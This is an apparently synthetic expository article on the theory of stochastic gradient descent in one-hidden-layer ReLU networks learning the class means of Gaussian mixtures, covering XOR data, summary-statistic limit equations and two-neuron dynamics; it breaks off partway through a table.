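# Learning the class means of a Gaussian mixture with stochastic gradient descent on a one-hidden-layer network

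## What does it mean for a network to learn the means of a Gaussian mixture?

A Gaussian mixture is a probability distribution for data that fall into noisy clusters. Each data point is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise. The centres are called class means. Machine learning theorists use the mixture as a stand-in for real categories, such as photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, where the examples in each category vary around a different centre.

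A one-hidden-layer network is the simplest neural network that can learn its own features. Each hidden neuron has a vector of weights, one per input coordinate, and responds to the part of the input that lies along this vector. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network by changing the weights a little after each example, in the direction that lowers the error on that example. Training uses only points and their labels, not the class means. A good deal of theoretical work since 2021 has studied whether the weight vectors nevertheless end up pointing at the class means. The question is difficult partly because "learning the means" can refer to several outcomes, and a network can achieve one of them while failing badly at another.

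### Two clusters, many clusters, and XOR

*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) sets up the smallest case, which has two clusters. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input x is a vector of d numbers, equal to μ plus noise if y = 1 and −μ plus noise if y = 0. The vector μ has length 1, and the noise in each coordinate is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 1/λ. A larger signal-to-noise ratio λ makes the clusters tighter.

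The clusters are tight in any single direction, but noise adds up across coordinates, and the whole noise vector has length about √(d/λ). With d = 1,000 and λ = 10, that is 10, ten times the length of the mean. Two points from the same cluster then lie about 14.1 apart, and two points from different clusters about 14.3. The task is easy only if you know which direction separates the clusters.

The general mixture has k clusters, with means μ₁, …, μ_k and probabilities p₁, …, p_k. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, let the label be any function of the cluster, so several clusters can share a label. When they do, the label does not identify the cluster.

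The standard example is the XOR mixture, which has four equally likely clusters centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular unit vectors. The clusters at μ and −μ have label 1, and those at ν and −ν have label 0. The mixture is named after the logical function "exclusive or", which Minsky and Papert made famous in 1969 as a function that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute.

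No hyperplane separates the two labels, however small the noise. Without a hidden layer, the network's score is w·x + b, and it predicts label 1 when the score is positive. The scores at μ and −μ add up to 2b, as do the scores at ν and −ν. The label-1 centres need two positive scores, which requires b > 0, but the label-0 centres need two negative scores, which requires b < 0. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023) chose this kind of data in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* because most earlier analyses had covered only problems whose best classifier is linear.

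A linear classifier with w = μ and b = 0 is enough for two clusters at μ and −μ, so this case doesn't need a hidden layer, as Ben Arous and colleagues acknowledge. They study it with hidden neurons anyway because it shows some of the same trouble as XOR and is easier to analyse.

### The network, the loss and the algorithm

The network has K hidden neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector W_i and a single output weight v_i, and the network's score is

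f(x) = v₁ g(W₁·x) + … + v_K g(W_K·x),

or v·g(Wx) for short. The function g is the ReLU, g(z) = max(z, 0), so a neuron is silent whenever the input lies on the wrong side of it. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), then turns the score into a probability for label 1. There are no constant (bias) terms.

This architecture can express the best rule in both problems. For two clusters, take W₁ = μ and W₂ = −μ with output weights c and −c. Since max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) = z, the score is just c(x·μ). For XOR, take four neurons at μ, −μ, ν and −ν with output weights c, c, −c and −c, which gives

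f(x) = c(|x·μ| − |x·ν|).

The score is positive exactly when the point lies further along the μ axis than along the ν axis. The 2022 paper describes this network in a footnote that omits two minus signs. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) note in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* that a network with fewer than four neurons cannot attain the best classifier.

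The loss is the cross-entropy, −y f(x) + log(1 + e^(f(x))), which is the negative log of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Weight decay adds the penalty (β/2)(‖v‖² + ‖W‖²), which pulls all weights towards zero. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) uses the squared error instead, for technical reasons, with the same kind of penalty.

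Online SGD starts from random weights and applies the update θ ← θ − δ∇L(θ) once per example, where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss including its penalty, and δ for the step size. It never returns to an old example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples n. When δ is of order 1/d, the weights need a number of steps proportional to d before they move appreciably, and this is why so much of the theory lets n and d grow in proportion. (The update rule printed in the 2023 paper lacks the δ in front of the weight-decay term. Taken literally, it would flatten the weights within about a thousand steps at the paper's own β of 0.01, in a run of 25,000.)

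### How well can any classifier do?

Noise limits how accurate any classifier can be. For two clusters, the only informative part of the input is the projection x·μ, which equals +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/√λ. The best rule predicts the cluster from the sign of this projection. It fails when the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which happens with probability Φ(−√λ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, call this probability the oracle risk, because the rule requires an oracle who already knows μ.

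For XOR, the best rule gives a point the label of the nearest of the four means. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees to lie along the two decision boundaries, each mean has coordinates ±1/√2, and the rule errs when noise flips the sign of exactly one coordinate. Each coordinate flips with probability p = Φ(−√(λ/2)), so the error is 2p(1 − p). This equals ½(1 − erf(√λ/2)²), the form that Refinetti and colleagues give, where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ.

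A learner that doesn't know μ has to estimate it from n labelled examples. It can flip the sign of every point with label 0, so that all n points scatter around μ, and average them. The squared distance between this average and μ is about d/(λn). With s = λn/d, classifying new points by the sign of their inner product with the average gives an error of Φ(−√(λs/(1 + s))). Lelarge and Miolane (2019) prove that no method, including SGD on any network, does better when n and d grow in proportion and μ points in a uniformly random direction.

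| λ | Two clusters, μ known | Two clusters, μ estimated from n = d examples | XOR, means known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 34.2% | 42.7% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.13% | 2.5% |

XOR is the much harder problem at equal λ. At λ = 10 its error floor is about thirty times as high, because centres with opposite labels are only √2 apart instead of 2, and each centre has two such neighbours. At λ = 0.5, even the oracle does only slightly better than chance on XOR.

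Simple formulas are rare for general mixtures, but the same pattern holds. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) proves that the best achievable error falls exponentially in the squared distance between the two closest means, divided by the noise variance. When the clusters are well separated, the best classifier is effectively the nearest-mean rule. The effect of having to estimate the means also carries over. An appendix to *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) treats several clusters with n/d fixed. In its formula, estimating a cluster's mean multiplies the noise variance by 1 + d/(λn_c), where n_c is the number of training examples from that cluster, so the increase is larger for rarer clusters.

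### One ratio, several definitions

Papers define the signal-to-noise ratio differently, so the same value can correspond to an easy problem in one paper and a hopeless one in another. Refinetti and colleagues use 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise per coordinate and the means are scaled to length 1, so λ is the square of their ratio. Their experiments at σ² = 0.1 have λ = 10, and those at σ = 0.05 have λ = 400, which is nearly noiseless.

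The literature on overfitting, which asks when a network that fits its training set perfectly still predicts well, defines the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) differently. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). The denominator is the length of the whole noise vector, which makes sense if the concern is that the network will memorise the noise. With means of length 1, SNR² = λ/d. A mixture with λ = 10 in 1,000 dimensions therefore has an SNR of only 0.1, although an oracle would misclassify fewer than one point in a thousand. Multiplying SNR² by the number of examples gives n·SNR² = λn/d, the quantity s from the estimation formula. With λ fixed, it is of order 1 when n is proportional to d. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps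 the same definition of SNR and takes "low SNR" to mean that n·SNR² is small.

The theorems in the overfitting papers do not carry over with the definition. In those papers each input has two patches, one with pure signal and one with pure noise. A classifier that uses only the signal patch makes no mistakes, so λ does not impose a minimum error rate. The threshold at which memorising noise becomes harmful also depends on the activation function. For the plain ReLU, *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) finds that n‖μ‖⁴ must exceed a multiple of σ⁴d for memorising noise to be harmless. In the units used here, this is a condition on λ²n/d, which equals λs, rather than on s alone. The estimation formula also depends on λs when s is small, because λs/(1 + s) is then close to λs.

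*Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), which includes the Gaussian mixture as a special case, uses another measure, the total signal power over all coordinates. When the noise has variance 1, this total corresponds to λ.

### Span, matching and accuracy

The weakest outcome is that the hidden neurons' weight vectors lie in the subspace spanned by the class means. In the 2023 paper by Ben Arous and colleagues, the alignment of a vector with a subspace is the length of its projection onto the subspace divided by its own length, and a vector lies in the subspace up to error ε if its alignment is at least 1 − ε. Reaching such a high alignment is a substantial achievement in high dimension, because a random vector in 1,000 dimensions has an alignment of only about 0.045 with the plane spanned by μ and ν.

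*Matching* is a stronger condition, in which each neuron with non-negligible weights points at one particular mean. *Accuracy* means that the error of the whole network is close to the floor in the table.

With only two clusters, the span and matching conditions are equivalent, because the span is a line and every non-zero vector on it points at μ or −μ. In XOR, weights can satisfy the span condition without matching the means, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show this. The label-1 centres are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the label-0 centres are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the data have more coordinates, setting all the weights there to zero makes the span condition hold exactly.

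Four neurons along the diagonals (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) all lie in the span, but each is 45 degrees away from its two nearest means, so matching fails. Accuracy also fails, whatever the output weights. Each centre activates two neurons, and all activations have the same size. The opposite centres (1, 0) and (−1, 0) together activate each neuron once, and so do (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two label-1 scores therefore have the same sum as the two label-0 scores, so one pair cannot both be positive while the other pair are both negative.

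The neurons can also lie on the means but be badly distributed, with two along (1, 0), one along (0, 1) and one along (0, −1). Suppose the first two have positive output weights and the other two have negative ones. Matching holds because each neuron points exactly at a mean, but no neuron covers (−1, 0). At a noisy point near that centre, both positive neurons are inactive and one of the negative ones is slightly active, so the score is below zero and the network predicts label 0. When the noise is small, the network misclassifies nearly all of that cluster, which makes up a quarter of the data. Even covering all four means would not be enough if the output weights had the wrong signs.

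Accuracy does not strictly require the weights to match the means either. Rotating all four neurons of the ideal XOR network by 10 degrees within the plane raises the error only from 2.5% to 3.9% at λ = 10. Training also does not necessarily stop at a perfect match. In a simulation by Refinetti and colleagues, the weights of an eight-neuron network reached the four XOR means and then drifted slightly away, because the minimum of the squared error lies a little away from the means.

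## Why does gradient descent pull the hidden weights towards the class means?

A single step of SGD moves a hidden neuron mostly at random, because the noise vector in one example is usually much longer than the class mean. The systematic part of the movement comes from the gradient averaged over the data distribution. For a Gaussian mixture, this average is a weighted sum of the class means and the network's current weight vectors. Much of the theory of SGD on these data builds on this fact.

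### The average gradient

For an input x with label y, let q be the probability that the network assigns to label 1, and let r = y − q be the residual. The residual is positive for examples with label 1 and negative for the others, and it is close to zero when the network is confident and right. Let A_i equal 1 if neuron i is active on x, meaning W_i·x > 0, and 0 otherwise. In this notation, the gradient that Ben Arous and colleagues derive makes SGD change W_i by δ times

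v_i r A_i x − βW_i.

Apart from weight decay, an example therefore changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on it. The weights then move along the input x, towards it if v_i and r have the same sign and away from it otherwise.

To average this over cluster a, we need the average of x multiplied by a function of x. Gaussian integration by parts, which statisticians call Stein's lemma, gives it:

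E[x φ(x)] = μ_a E[φ(x)] + (1/λ) E[∇φ(x)].

The identity holds because the slope of the Gaussian density at x is −λ(x − μ_a) times its height. So x − μ_a times the density equals −1/λ times the density's derivative, and integration by parts moves that derivative onto φ.

Here φ is r A_i, which varies with x in two ways. The probability q varies smoothly with the score f, whose gradient is the sum of v_j A_j W_j over all neurons. A_i jumps from 0 to 1 where x crosses the plane W_i·x = 0, and the jump points along W_i. Putting in both and summing over the clusters gives the average step on W_i, again in units of δ:

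v_i Σ_a p_a E_a[r A_i] μ_a − (v_i/λ) Σ_j v_j E[q(1 − q) A_i A_j] W_j + (v_i/λ) D_i W_i − βW_i.

E_a is the average over cluster a, and D_i is the probability density of W_i·x at zero times the average residual there.

The sum over the means moves the hidden weights towards or away from the class means. The strength of each mean's pull depends on how common its cluster is, how often the neuron is active on it and how large the network's error on it still is. A neuron with a positive output weight moves towards the means with label 1 and away from those with label 0, and a neuron with a negative output weight does the opposite. The pull weakens as the network becomes accurate, because the residuals shrink.

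The double-indexed sum enters with a minus sign and penalizes noise that reaches the score. Its j = i term shortens W_i. When neurons i and j are active together, the j term pushes W_i away from W_j if their output weights have the same sign, and towards W_j if the signs are opposite, because the two neurons can then cancel each other's noise. The D_i term exists only because the ReLU has a kink, and it can change only the length of W_i. Weight decay shortens W_i.

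W_i⊥ is the part of W_i orthogonal to all the means, so they contribute nothing to its average gradient. This gradient is a combination of the orthogonal parts of the existing weights. If these parts are all zero, it keeps them at zero; otherwise it can shrink, stretch or mix them. For very tight clusters, both terms with 1/λ vanish, and weight decay alone removes the orthogonal parts.

### A small random start

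Suppose all weights start small and random, so the score is close to zero and q is close to ½. The residual is then about ½ for label 1 and about −½ for label 0.

With two clusters, let P be the probability that neuron i is active on a point from the cluster at μ. By symmetry it is active on the cluster at −μ with probability 1 − P. The cluster at μ contributes ¼ v_i P μ to the average step. The cluster at −μ has a negative residual and a negative mean, so it contributes ¼ v_i (1 − P) μ. The sum is

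(v_i/4) μ,

whatever the value of P. Neurons with positive output weights immediately move towards μ and those with negative output weights move towards −μ, no matter where they start.

Take d = 1,000, δ = 1/d, and a neuron with v_i = 0.1 and ‖W_i‖ = 0.1. By chance its initial overlap with μ is about 0.003 in size. The pull adds 0.000025 per step, so it outgrows the accident of the starting point after about 130 steps. (A remark in the 2022 paper states that the pull vanishes for a neuron with no overlap with μ. The calculation behind the remark leaves out the mean of x·μ, which is ±1, and the paper's own equations for tight clusters give v_i/4.)

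In XOR the clusters at μ and −μ have the same label, so both attract the same neurons. Their contributions are (v_i/8)Pμ and −(v_i/8)(1 − P)μ, which add up to (v_i/8)(2P − 1)μ. A random neuron is active on either cluster about half the time, so P is close to ½ and the two pulls nearly cancel. What survives is proportional to the overlap that the neuron already has:

0.1 v_i √λ (W_i·μ / ‖W_i‖) μ, approximately.

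At d = 1,000 and λ = 10, this pull is typically about 25 times weaker than in the two-cluster problem. The clusters at ν and −ν give the same expression with the opposite sign, so a neuron with a positive output weight slowly gains overlap with μ or −μ and loses its overlap with ν. The sign of its tiny chance overlap with μ determines whether it moves towards μ or −μ.

The starting point is therefore close to a saddle of the average loss. For this neuron the loss falls in both directions along the μ axis, rises along the ν axis, and is nearly flat in between. The pull is proportional to the overlap, so the overlap grows exponentially. It has to grow by a factor of about √d to become appreciable, which takes on the order of d log d steps, compared with order d for two clusters.

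*Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) develops a general theory of feature learning that starts from the same kind of calculation. It calls the directions in which the gradient tends to point at a random start "gradient features". It computes them for mixtures with two labels and up to 2d clusters, and proves that gradient descent with suitable settings reaches a small error by learning them.

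### A handful of numbers instead of thousands

The average gradient at the start of training shows which way the weights first move. Following them further would require tracking all Kd hidden weights, but the structure of the data makes most of this information redundant.

The loss depends on the input only through the numbers W_i·x and the label. Within a cluster these numbers are jointly Gaussian, with means W_i·μ_a and covariances W_i·W_j/λ. So the probability distribution of the loss depends on the weights only through a few summary statistics:

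- the output weights v_i;
- the overlaps with the means, m_i = W_i·μ for two clusters, and a second overlap W_i·ν for XOR;
- the inner products R⊥_ij = W_i⊥·W_j⊥ of the orthogonal parts.

Seven numbers are enough to track a network with two hidden neurons trained on two clusters, whatever the dimension. For a network with four hidden neurons trained on XOR, 22 numbers are enough, whereas the network has 4,004 weights when d = 1,000.

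Physicists developed this reduction in the 1990s. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla studied a "student" network that learns from labels produced by a "teacher" network with fixed weights. The inputs have zero mean and no clusters, and the teacher's weight vectors correspond to the class means here. They track the inner products among the student's weight vectors and between the student's and the teacher's. In the limit of large dimension d, these inner products follow ordinary differential equations if the step size is η/d and time is the number of examples divided by d.

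In Saad and Solla's solution for three student neurons and three teacher neurons, the student neurons lie almost in the span of the teacher vectors before they match individual teacher neurons. They first all settle on the same equal mixture of the three teacher vectors, and the error stays on a plateau. Small differences left over from the random start eventually grow, and each student neuron aligns with a different teacher neuron. The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the step size. However, a larger step size leaves each student neuron with a component outside the span of the teacher vectors. Saad and Solla found that learning at a very small step size tends to eliminate this component.

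The derivation was in the style of physics, and consisted of writing down the update, squaring it, averaging, and letting the dimension go to infinity. *Align, then memorise* (2020) repeats it for a variant of backpropagation. It describes the method as heuristic and credits the proof for ordinary backpropagation to Goldt and colleagues. Their *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) applies the equations to students with more neurons than their teacher. Work on clustered inputs goes back at least to 1995, when Marangi, Biehl and Solla published "Supervised learning from clustered input examples". In 2021, Refinetti and colleagues derived equations of this kind for XOR, for networks that already have some overlap with the means when training starts.

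### The limit theorem

Ben Arous and colleagues put these derivations into one theorem in 2022. It allows any finite list of statistics that meets two conditions.

One condition requires, among other things, that the random part of the gradient have length at most about 1/√δ, where δ is the step size. For a mixture this length is of order √(d/λ), so at fixed λ the bound allows step sizes up to order 1/d.

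The other condition is that the statistics form a closed system. In the limit, their average change in one step and the size of the random fluctuations around it must depend on the weights only through the current values of the statistics. The output weights, overlaps and R⊥ meet this condition in both the two-cluster problem and XOR.

Now measure time as the number of steps multiplied by δ, and let d go to infinity. The theorem states that the random path of the statistics converges to the solution of

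du = [−f(u) + g(u)] dt + √Σ(u) dB,

where u is the list of statistics and B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter. This equation is the *effective dynamics*. It has three ingredients:

- The population drift −f is what the statistics would do if training followed the average gradient in infinitely small steps.
- The corrector g is an extra systematic change due to the randomness of the steps.
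- The diffusion matrix Σ sets the size of the jitter that remains in the limit.

For the natural statistics of the mixture problems Σ is zero. The jitter in one step is of order δ, and over 1/δ steps it accumulates only to order √δ, which vanishes. The path becomes deterministic, and Ben Arous and colleagues call this the ballistic phase. For two clusters, the equations are:

| Statistic | Change per unit of time under the average gradient | Correction when δ = c/d |
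|---|---|---|
| v_i | E[r A_i (W_i·x)] − βv_i | 0 |
| m_i | v_i E[r A_i (x·μ)] − βm_i | 0 |
| R⊥_ij | v_i E[r A_i (x·W_j⊥)] + v_j E[r A_j (x·W_i⊥)] − 2βR⊥_ij | (c/λ) v_i v_j E[r² A_i A_j] |

XOR only adds a second equation, of the same form as the one for m_i, for the overlaps with ν. The next section covers what these equations imply for two clusters and two neurons.

Gheissari and Jagannath give the limit for any fixed number of clusters and neurons when the number of samples is proportional to d. Their version requires a loss with three continuous derivatives, so it does not cover the ReLU as stated, although the 2022 paper checks the conditions for the ReLU directly in its two examples. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) restates the theorem and uses it to track the statistics of online SGD.

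### Where the correction comes from

The correction affects R⊥ but not m_i or v_i, and the reason is simple enough to show in a few lines. Write G_i⊥ for the part of the loss gradient for W_i that is orthogonal to the means. After one step, the new inner product of two orthogonal parts is

(W_i⊥ − δG_i⊥)·(W_j⊥ − δG_j⊥) = R⊥_ij − δ(W_i⊥·G_j⊥ + W_j⊥·G_i⊥) + δ² G_i⊥·G_j⊥.

The middle term, averaged over the data, gives the population drift. In low dimension we could throw the last term away, because δ² is tiny compared with δ. In high dimension we cannot. Both gradients contain the same noise vector, so G_i⊥·G_j⊥ is close to v_i v_j r² A_i A_j times the squared length of the noise, which is about d/λ. With δ = c/d, the last term becomes

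δ² · v_i v_j r² A_i A_j · d/λ = δ · (c/λ) v_i v_j r² A_i A_j,

which is of the same order as the drift. The average over the data is the entry in the table. Saad and Solla's equations contain its ancestor, a term proportional to η². The overlaps and output weights have no such term because they are linear in the weights, so no square appears when the weights change.

Suppose d = 1,000, λ = 10, δ = 1/d and v_i = 1, and the weights start small. Each step on which the neuron is active moves its weights by about 0.0005 along μ and by a random vector of length about 0.005 outside the span. The movements along μ add up directly, but the random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so only their squared lengths add up. After 1,000 steps, with the neuron active on about half of them, its weights have moved about 0.25 along μ and about 0.11 outside the span.

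Using a step size ten times smaller and ten times as many examples gives the same movement along μ but cuts the squared length outside the span by a factor of ten. As the step size falls below order 1/d, the correction disappears and SGD follows the average gradient. Ben Arous and colleagues call this range sub-critical and the scale 1/d critical. For step sizes much larger than 1/d, the accumulated noise grows without limit and the equations may not exist.

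The correction can also change where training ends up. Ben Arous and colleagues first show this outside classification, on the problem of estimating a hidden unit vector from a stream of noisy matrices. Let κ be the signal strength in this problem (not the λ of the mixture). With step size c/d, the squared length of the weights orthogonal to the hidden vector settles at c instead of zero, and a small overlap with the hidden vector then changes at a rate of 4(κ − c). SGD therefore learns the hidden vector only if κ exceeds c, while gradient descent with infinitely small steps would learn it for any positive κ.

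### Noise near the fixed points

The deterministic equations don't describe training well where their right-hand side is zero, because only small random fluctuations remain there. A random start in the XOR problem is such a point. In the limit, it has no overlap with μ or ν, and the equations would keep it there forever. Real networks leave this point because their initial overlaps are of order 1/√d.

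To see this phase, Ben Arous and colleagues multiply the overlap by √d and apply the theorem again. At this magnification the jitter no longer vanishes. In the matrix problem with c = 1, once the length of the weights has settled, the magnified overlap M follows

dM = 4(κ − 1) M dt + 2√2 dB.

The overlap follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a drift proportional to its current value. The drift pulls the overlap back towards zero if κ < 1 and pushes it away if κ > 1, after which the deterministic equations describe its motion. Simulations in dimension 1,500 with κ = 0.8 and κ = 1.2 show both behaviours. Ben Arous and colleagues expect SGD to need about d log d steps when κ > 1, the same count as in the XOR calculation, though they do not prove it.

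Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, works this out for networks without a hidden layer. The outcome depends on the information exponent, which is the lowest power of the overlap that appears in the average loss near zero overlap. At exponent three or more, the spring always pulls back. At exponent two, it can pull back or push away, and in phase retrieval (recovering a vector from measurements that have lost their sign) the step size and noise level determine which.

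By the same measure, the small-start calculation gives an exponent of one for two clusters and two for XOR. In XOR, the overlap of a hidden neuron grows at a rate of roughly 0.1√λ v_i/‖W_i‖ − β, where β is the weight decay, so the sign of this rate isn't fixed in advance either.

It is less clear how far this fine-grained picture applies beyond Gaussian data than it is for the deterministic equations. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that the deterministic limit is the same for many other kinds of noise, but they give an example in which the jitter near a fixed point differs.

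### One very large step

Online SGD takes many tiny steps. Another line of work instead studies a single large gradient step on the first layer, computed on a whole batch of examples. The second layer is then trained on fresh examples by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights). This approach is appealing because the result of one step can be written down almost exactly.

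*Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) does this for Gaussian mixtures with squared-error loss. The width, the dimension and the number of examples all grow in proportion, whereas K stays fixed in the limit theorem above. Each cluster's covariance matrix is the identity plus a few directions of larger variance, and the label depends on the cluster and on one projection of the input.

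Their central lemma is that the gradient for the whole first layer is close to a matrix of rank one. Up to constants, the step moves neuron i by its output weight times

(y₁x₁ + … + y_n x_n)/n,

the average of the inputs weighted by their labels. All neurons move along the same line, some forwards and some backwards, so one step can teach the network only one direction.

For two clusters at μ and −μ with labels ±1, this vector is the sign-flipped average from the first section, so the first step of training on a large batch already contains an optimal estimate of μ. For XOR, the points around μ and −μ cancel, as do those around ν and −ν, so the average is pure noise. This is the batch version of the cancellation at the small random start.

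How much the network benefits depends on the size of the step. Let b be the exponent for which the step size times the largest variance of the data in any direction grows like d^b. Demir and Doğan prove that for b below 1 the trained network has the same limiting training error as a network whose activation is a polynomial plus independent noise, and the same test error under one further technical assumption. The polynomial's degree depends on b:

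| Exponent b | Degree of the equivalent polynomial |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1 |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | 2 |
| between 2/3 and 3/4 | 3 |

The degree keeps rising as b approaches 1. So the hidden layer does no more than a noisy linear model would when b is below 1/2, and the network starts to use the learned direction nonlinearly once b exceeds 1/2.

When the variance of the data stays bounded and b is below 1, the step barely turns individual neurons towards the shared direction. Each neuron's weight vector starts with length close to 1 and moves by an amount of order d^(b−1), which goes to zero. The shared direction still matters because thousands of neurons have a small component along it, and the second layer can add these components up. A network can thus improve through feature learning while each neuron's alignment with the learned direction stays close to zero, far from satisfying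 even the span condition. A neuron moves by an amount comparable to its own length only at b = 1, which the polynomial theorem doesn't cover.

In simulations with d = n = 1,000 and two clusters, the polynomial model's test error closely matched the network's for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations at every width that Demir and Doğan tried. The error fell as b rose. At fixed b, it was lower when the data had more variance along a few directions and the step size was smaller than when the data had less variance along those directions and the step size was larger.

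These results have a large gap as evidence about class means, because the theorems set every class mean to zero. The clusters differ only in the shape of their noise, which is the reverse of the mixtures in the rest of this literature. Demir and Doğan argue that a non-zero mean would act much like an extra direction of large variance, but they only sketch this extension and do not prove it.

Demir and Doğan also compared the polynomial model with the network on clothing images from a generative model trained on Fashion-MNIST. The two tasks were telling T-shirts from trousers and telling sandals from ankle boots. The polynomial model again matched the network when the classes kept their different means, and the errors were lower than with the mean subtracted from each class.

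## With two clusters and two hidden neurons, does SGD find both means?

SGD finds both means in about half of all runs, depending on the random signs of the two output weights. Ben Arous and colleagues derived this for tight clusters in their 2022 paper. The failure to find both means also occurs in XOR.

### The equations without noise

The seven summary statistics for this network are v₁, v₂, m₁, m₂, R⊥₁₁, R⊥₁₂ and R⊥₂₂. Their equations hold at any λ but contain averages over Gaussian noise that have no simple formula. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore take d to infinity first, then λ.

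In this limit every input is either μ or −μ. Neuron i is active at μ if m_i is positive and at −μ if m_i is negative, so it responds to one cluster only. Let s_i be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label on that cluster. Each cluster supplies half of the examples, so the equations become

dm_i/dt = (s_i/2) v_i − βm_i,

dv_i/dt = (s_i/2) m_i − βv_i,

dR⊥_ij/dt = −2βR⊥_ij.

One unit of time is 1/δ examples, or d examples when δ = 1/d. The neurons interact only through s_i. If they respond to different clusters, s_i = 1/(1 + e^(v_i m_i)), and each neuron trains independently of the other. If they respond to the same cluster, they share that cluster's error, so s₁ = s₂ = 1/(1 + e^(v₁m₁ + v₂m₂)).

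The last equation implies the span condition, because the part of each weight vector outside the span shrinks by a factor of e every 1/β units of time, or 10d examples at β = 0.1. The correction for large steps drops out because it is proportional to 1/λ.

Ben Arous and colleagues note that the equations are the same whether d goes to infinity before λ or λ grows without bound with d, at any rate. For a large fixed λ, the equations omit terms of order 1/λ, so the simplified path stays close to the true one over any fixed time interval.

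### Where training can come to rest

Subtracting and adding the first two equations separates them:

d(v_i − m_i)/dt = −(s_i/2 + β)(v_i − m_i),

d(v_i + m_i)/dt = (s_i/2 − β)(v_i + m_i).

The difference m_i − v_i always shrinks, so every resting point has m_i = v_i. The sum m_i + v_i rests either at zero, where the neuron has vanished, or where s_i = 2β. In the second case, the neuron grows until the network gives the wrong label a probability of exactly 2β on that neuron's cluster, which is 20% at β = 0.1.

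Setting s_i = 2β in the formulas for s_i gives the size of the weights. Let C = log((1 − 2β)/(2β)). If the two neurons are on different clusters, each has v_i² = C, and if they are on the same cluster, v₁² + v₂² = C. At β = 0.1, C is log 4, about 1.39. These solutions exist only for β below 1/4, as discussed in a later section.

| Resting point | Output weights at β = 0.1 | Probability given to the right label | Loss, with penalty |
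|---|---|---|---|
| No mean found | v₁ = v₂ = 0 | 50% on both clusters | 0.693 |
| One mean found | same sign, v₁² + v₂² = 1.39 | 80% on one cluster, 50% on the other | 0.597 |
| Both means found | 1.18 and −1.18, in either order | 80% on both clusters | 0.500 |

The solutions that find both means are two isolated points. The solutions that find only one mean form two quarter-circles of radius 1.18 in the (v₁, v₂) plane. Both neurons point at μ on the quarter-circle where both output weights are positive, and at −μ on the one where both are negative. The two clusters contribute separately to the loss, so finding one mean reduces the loss by exactly half as much as finding both.

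At the good points, the score is f(x) = C(x·μ), and its sign gives the optimal classifier at any noise level. The 80% reflects the network's confidence, which weight decay limits.

On the positive quarter-circle the score is C·max(x·μ, 0). At −μ both neurons output zero, so the score is zero and the network gives each label a probability of one half. Ben Arous and colleagues count this whole cluster, half of the data, as misclassified. These points are ties, and labeling each one by a coin toss would reduce the error to a quarter. Someone who knew which mean was missing could repair the classifier by raising the decision threshold from 50% to, say, 65%. This would not change the training loss, which is log 2 on the missed cluster, the same as for a blind guess.

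Both the span condition and the matching condition hold at these bad points. The network fails because no neuron covers the other mean.

### The signs decide

Now start training as Ben Arous and colleagues do, with output weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and hidden weights in random directions. In high dimension a random direction has almost no overlap with μ, so m₁ and m₂ start at zero. From there the equations have the solution

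v_i(t) = v_i(0) e^(−βt) cosh(h_i/2),

m_i(t) = v_i(0) e^(−βt) sinh(h_i/2),

where h_i starts at zero and grows at the rate s_i. Differentiating both lines gives back the equations.

Since cosh is positive, v_i never changes sign. Since h_i is positive after the start, m_i always has the sign of v_i(0). Therefore, throughout training, as in the first steps, neurons with positive output weights move towards μ and those with negative output weights move towards −μ.

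With β = 0.1, training starts at v₁ = 1 and m₁ = 0. The network's initial output favors neither class, so s₁ = ½. The overlap m₁ then grows at a rate of 0.25 and v₁ shrinks at a rate of 0.1, so after 0.1 units of time they are about 0.025 and 0.99. Repeating such steps for two starts that differ only in the sign of v₂ gives the following paths, where each entry lists v_i and then m_i.

| Time | v₂(0) = −0.5: neuron 1 | v₂(0) = −0.5: neuron 2 | v₂(0) = 0.5: neuron 1 | v₂(0) = 0.5: neuron 2 |
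|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0 | −0.50, 0 | 1.00, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.38 | −0.46, −0.21 | 0.90, 0.37 | 0.45, 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.94, 0.72 | −0.54, −0.44 | 0.91, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.34 |
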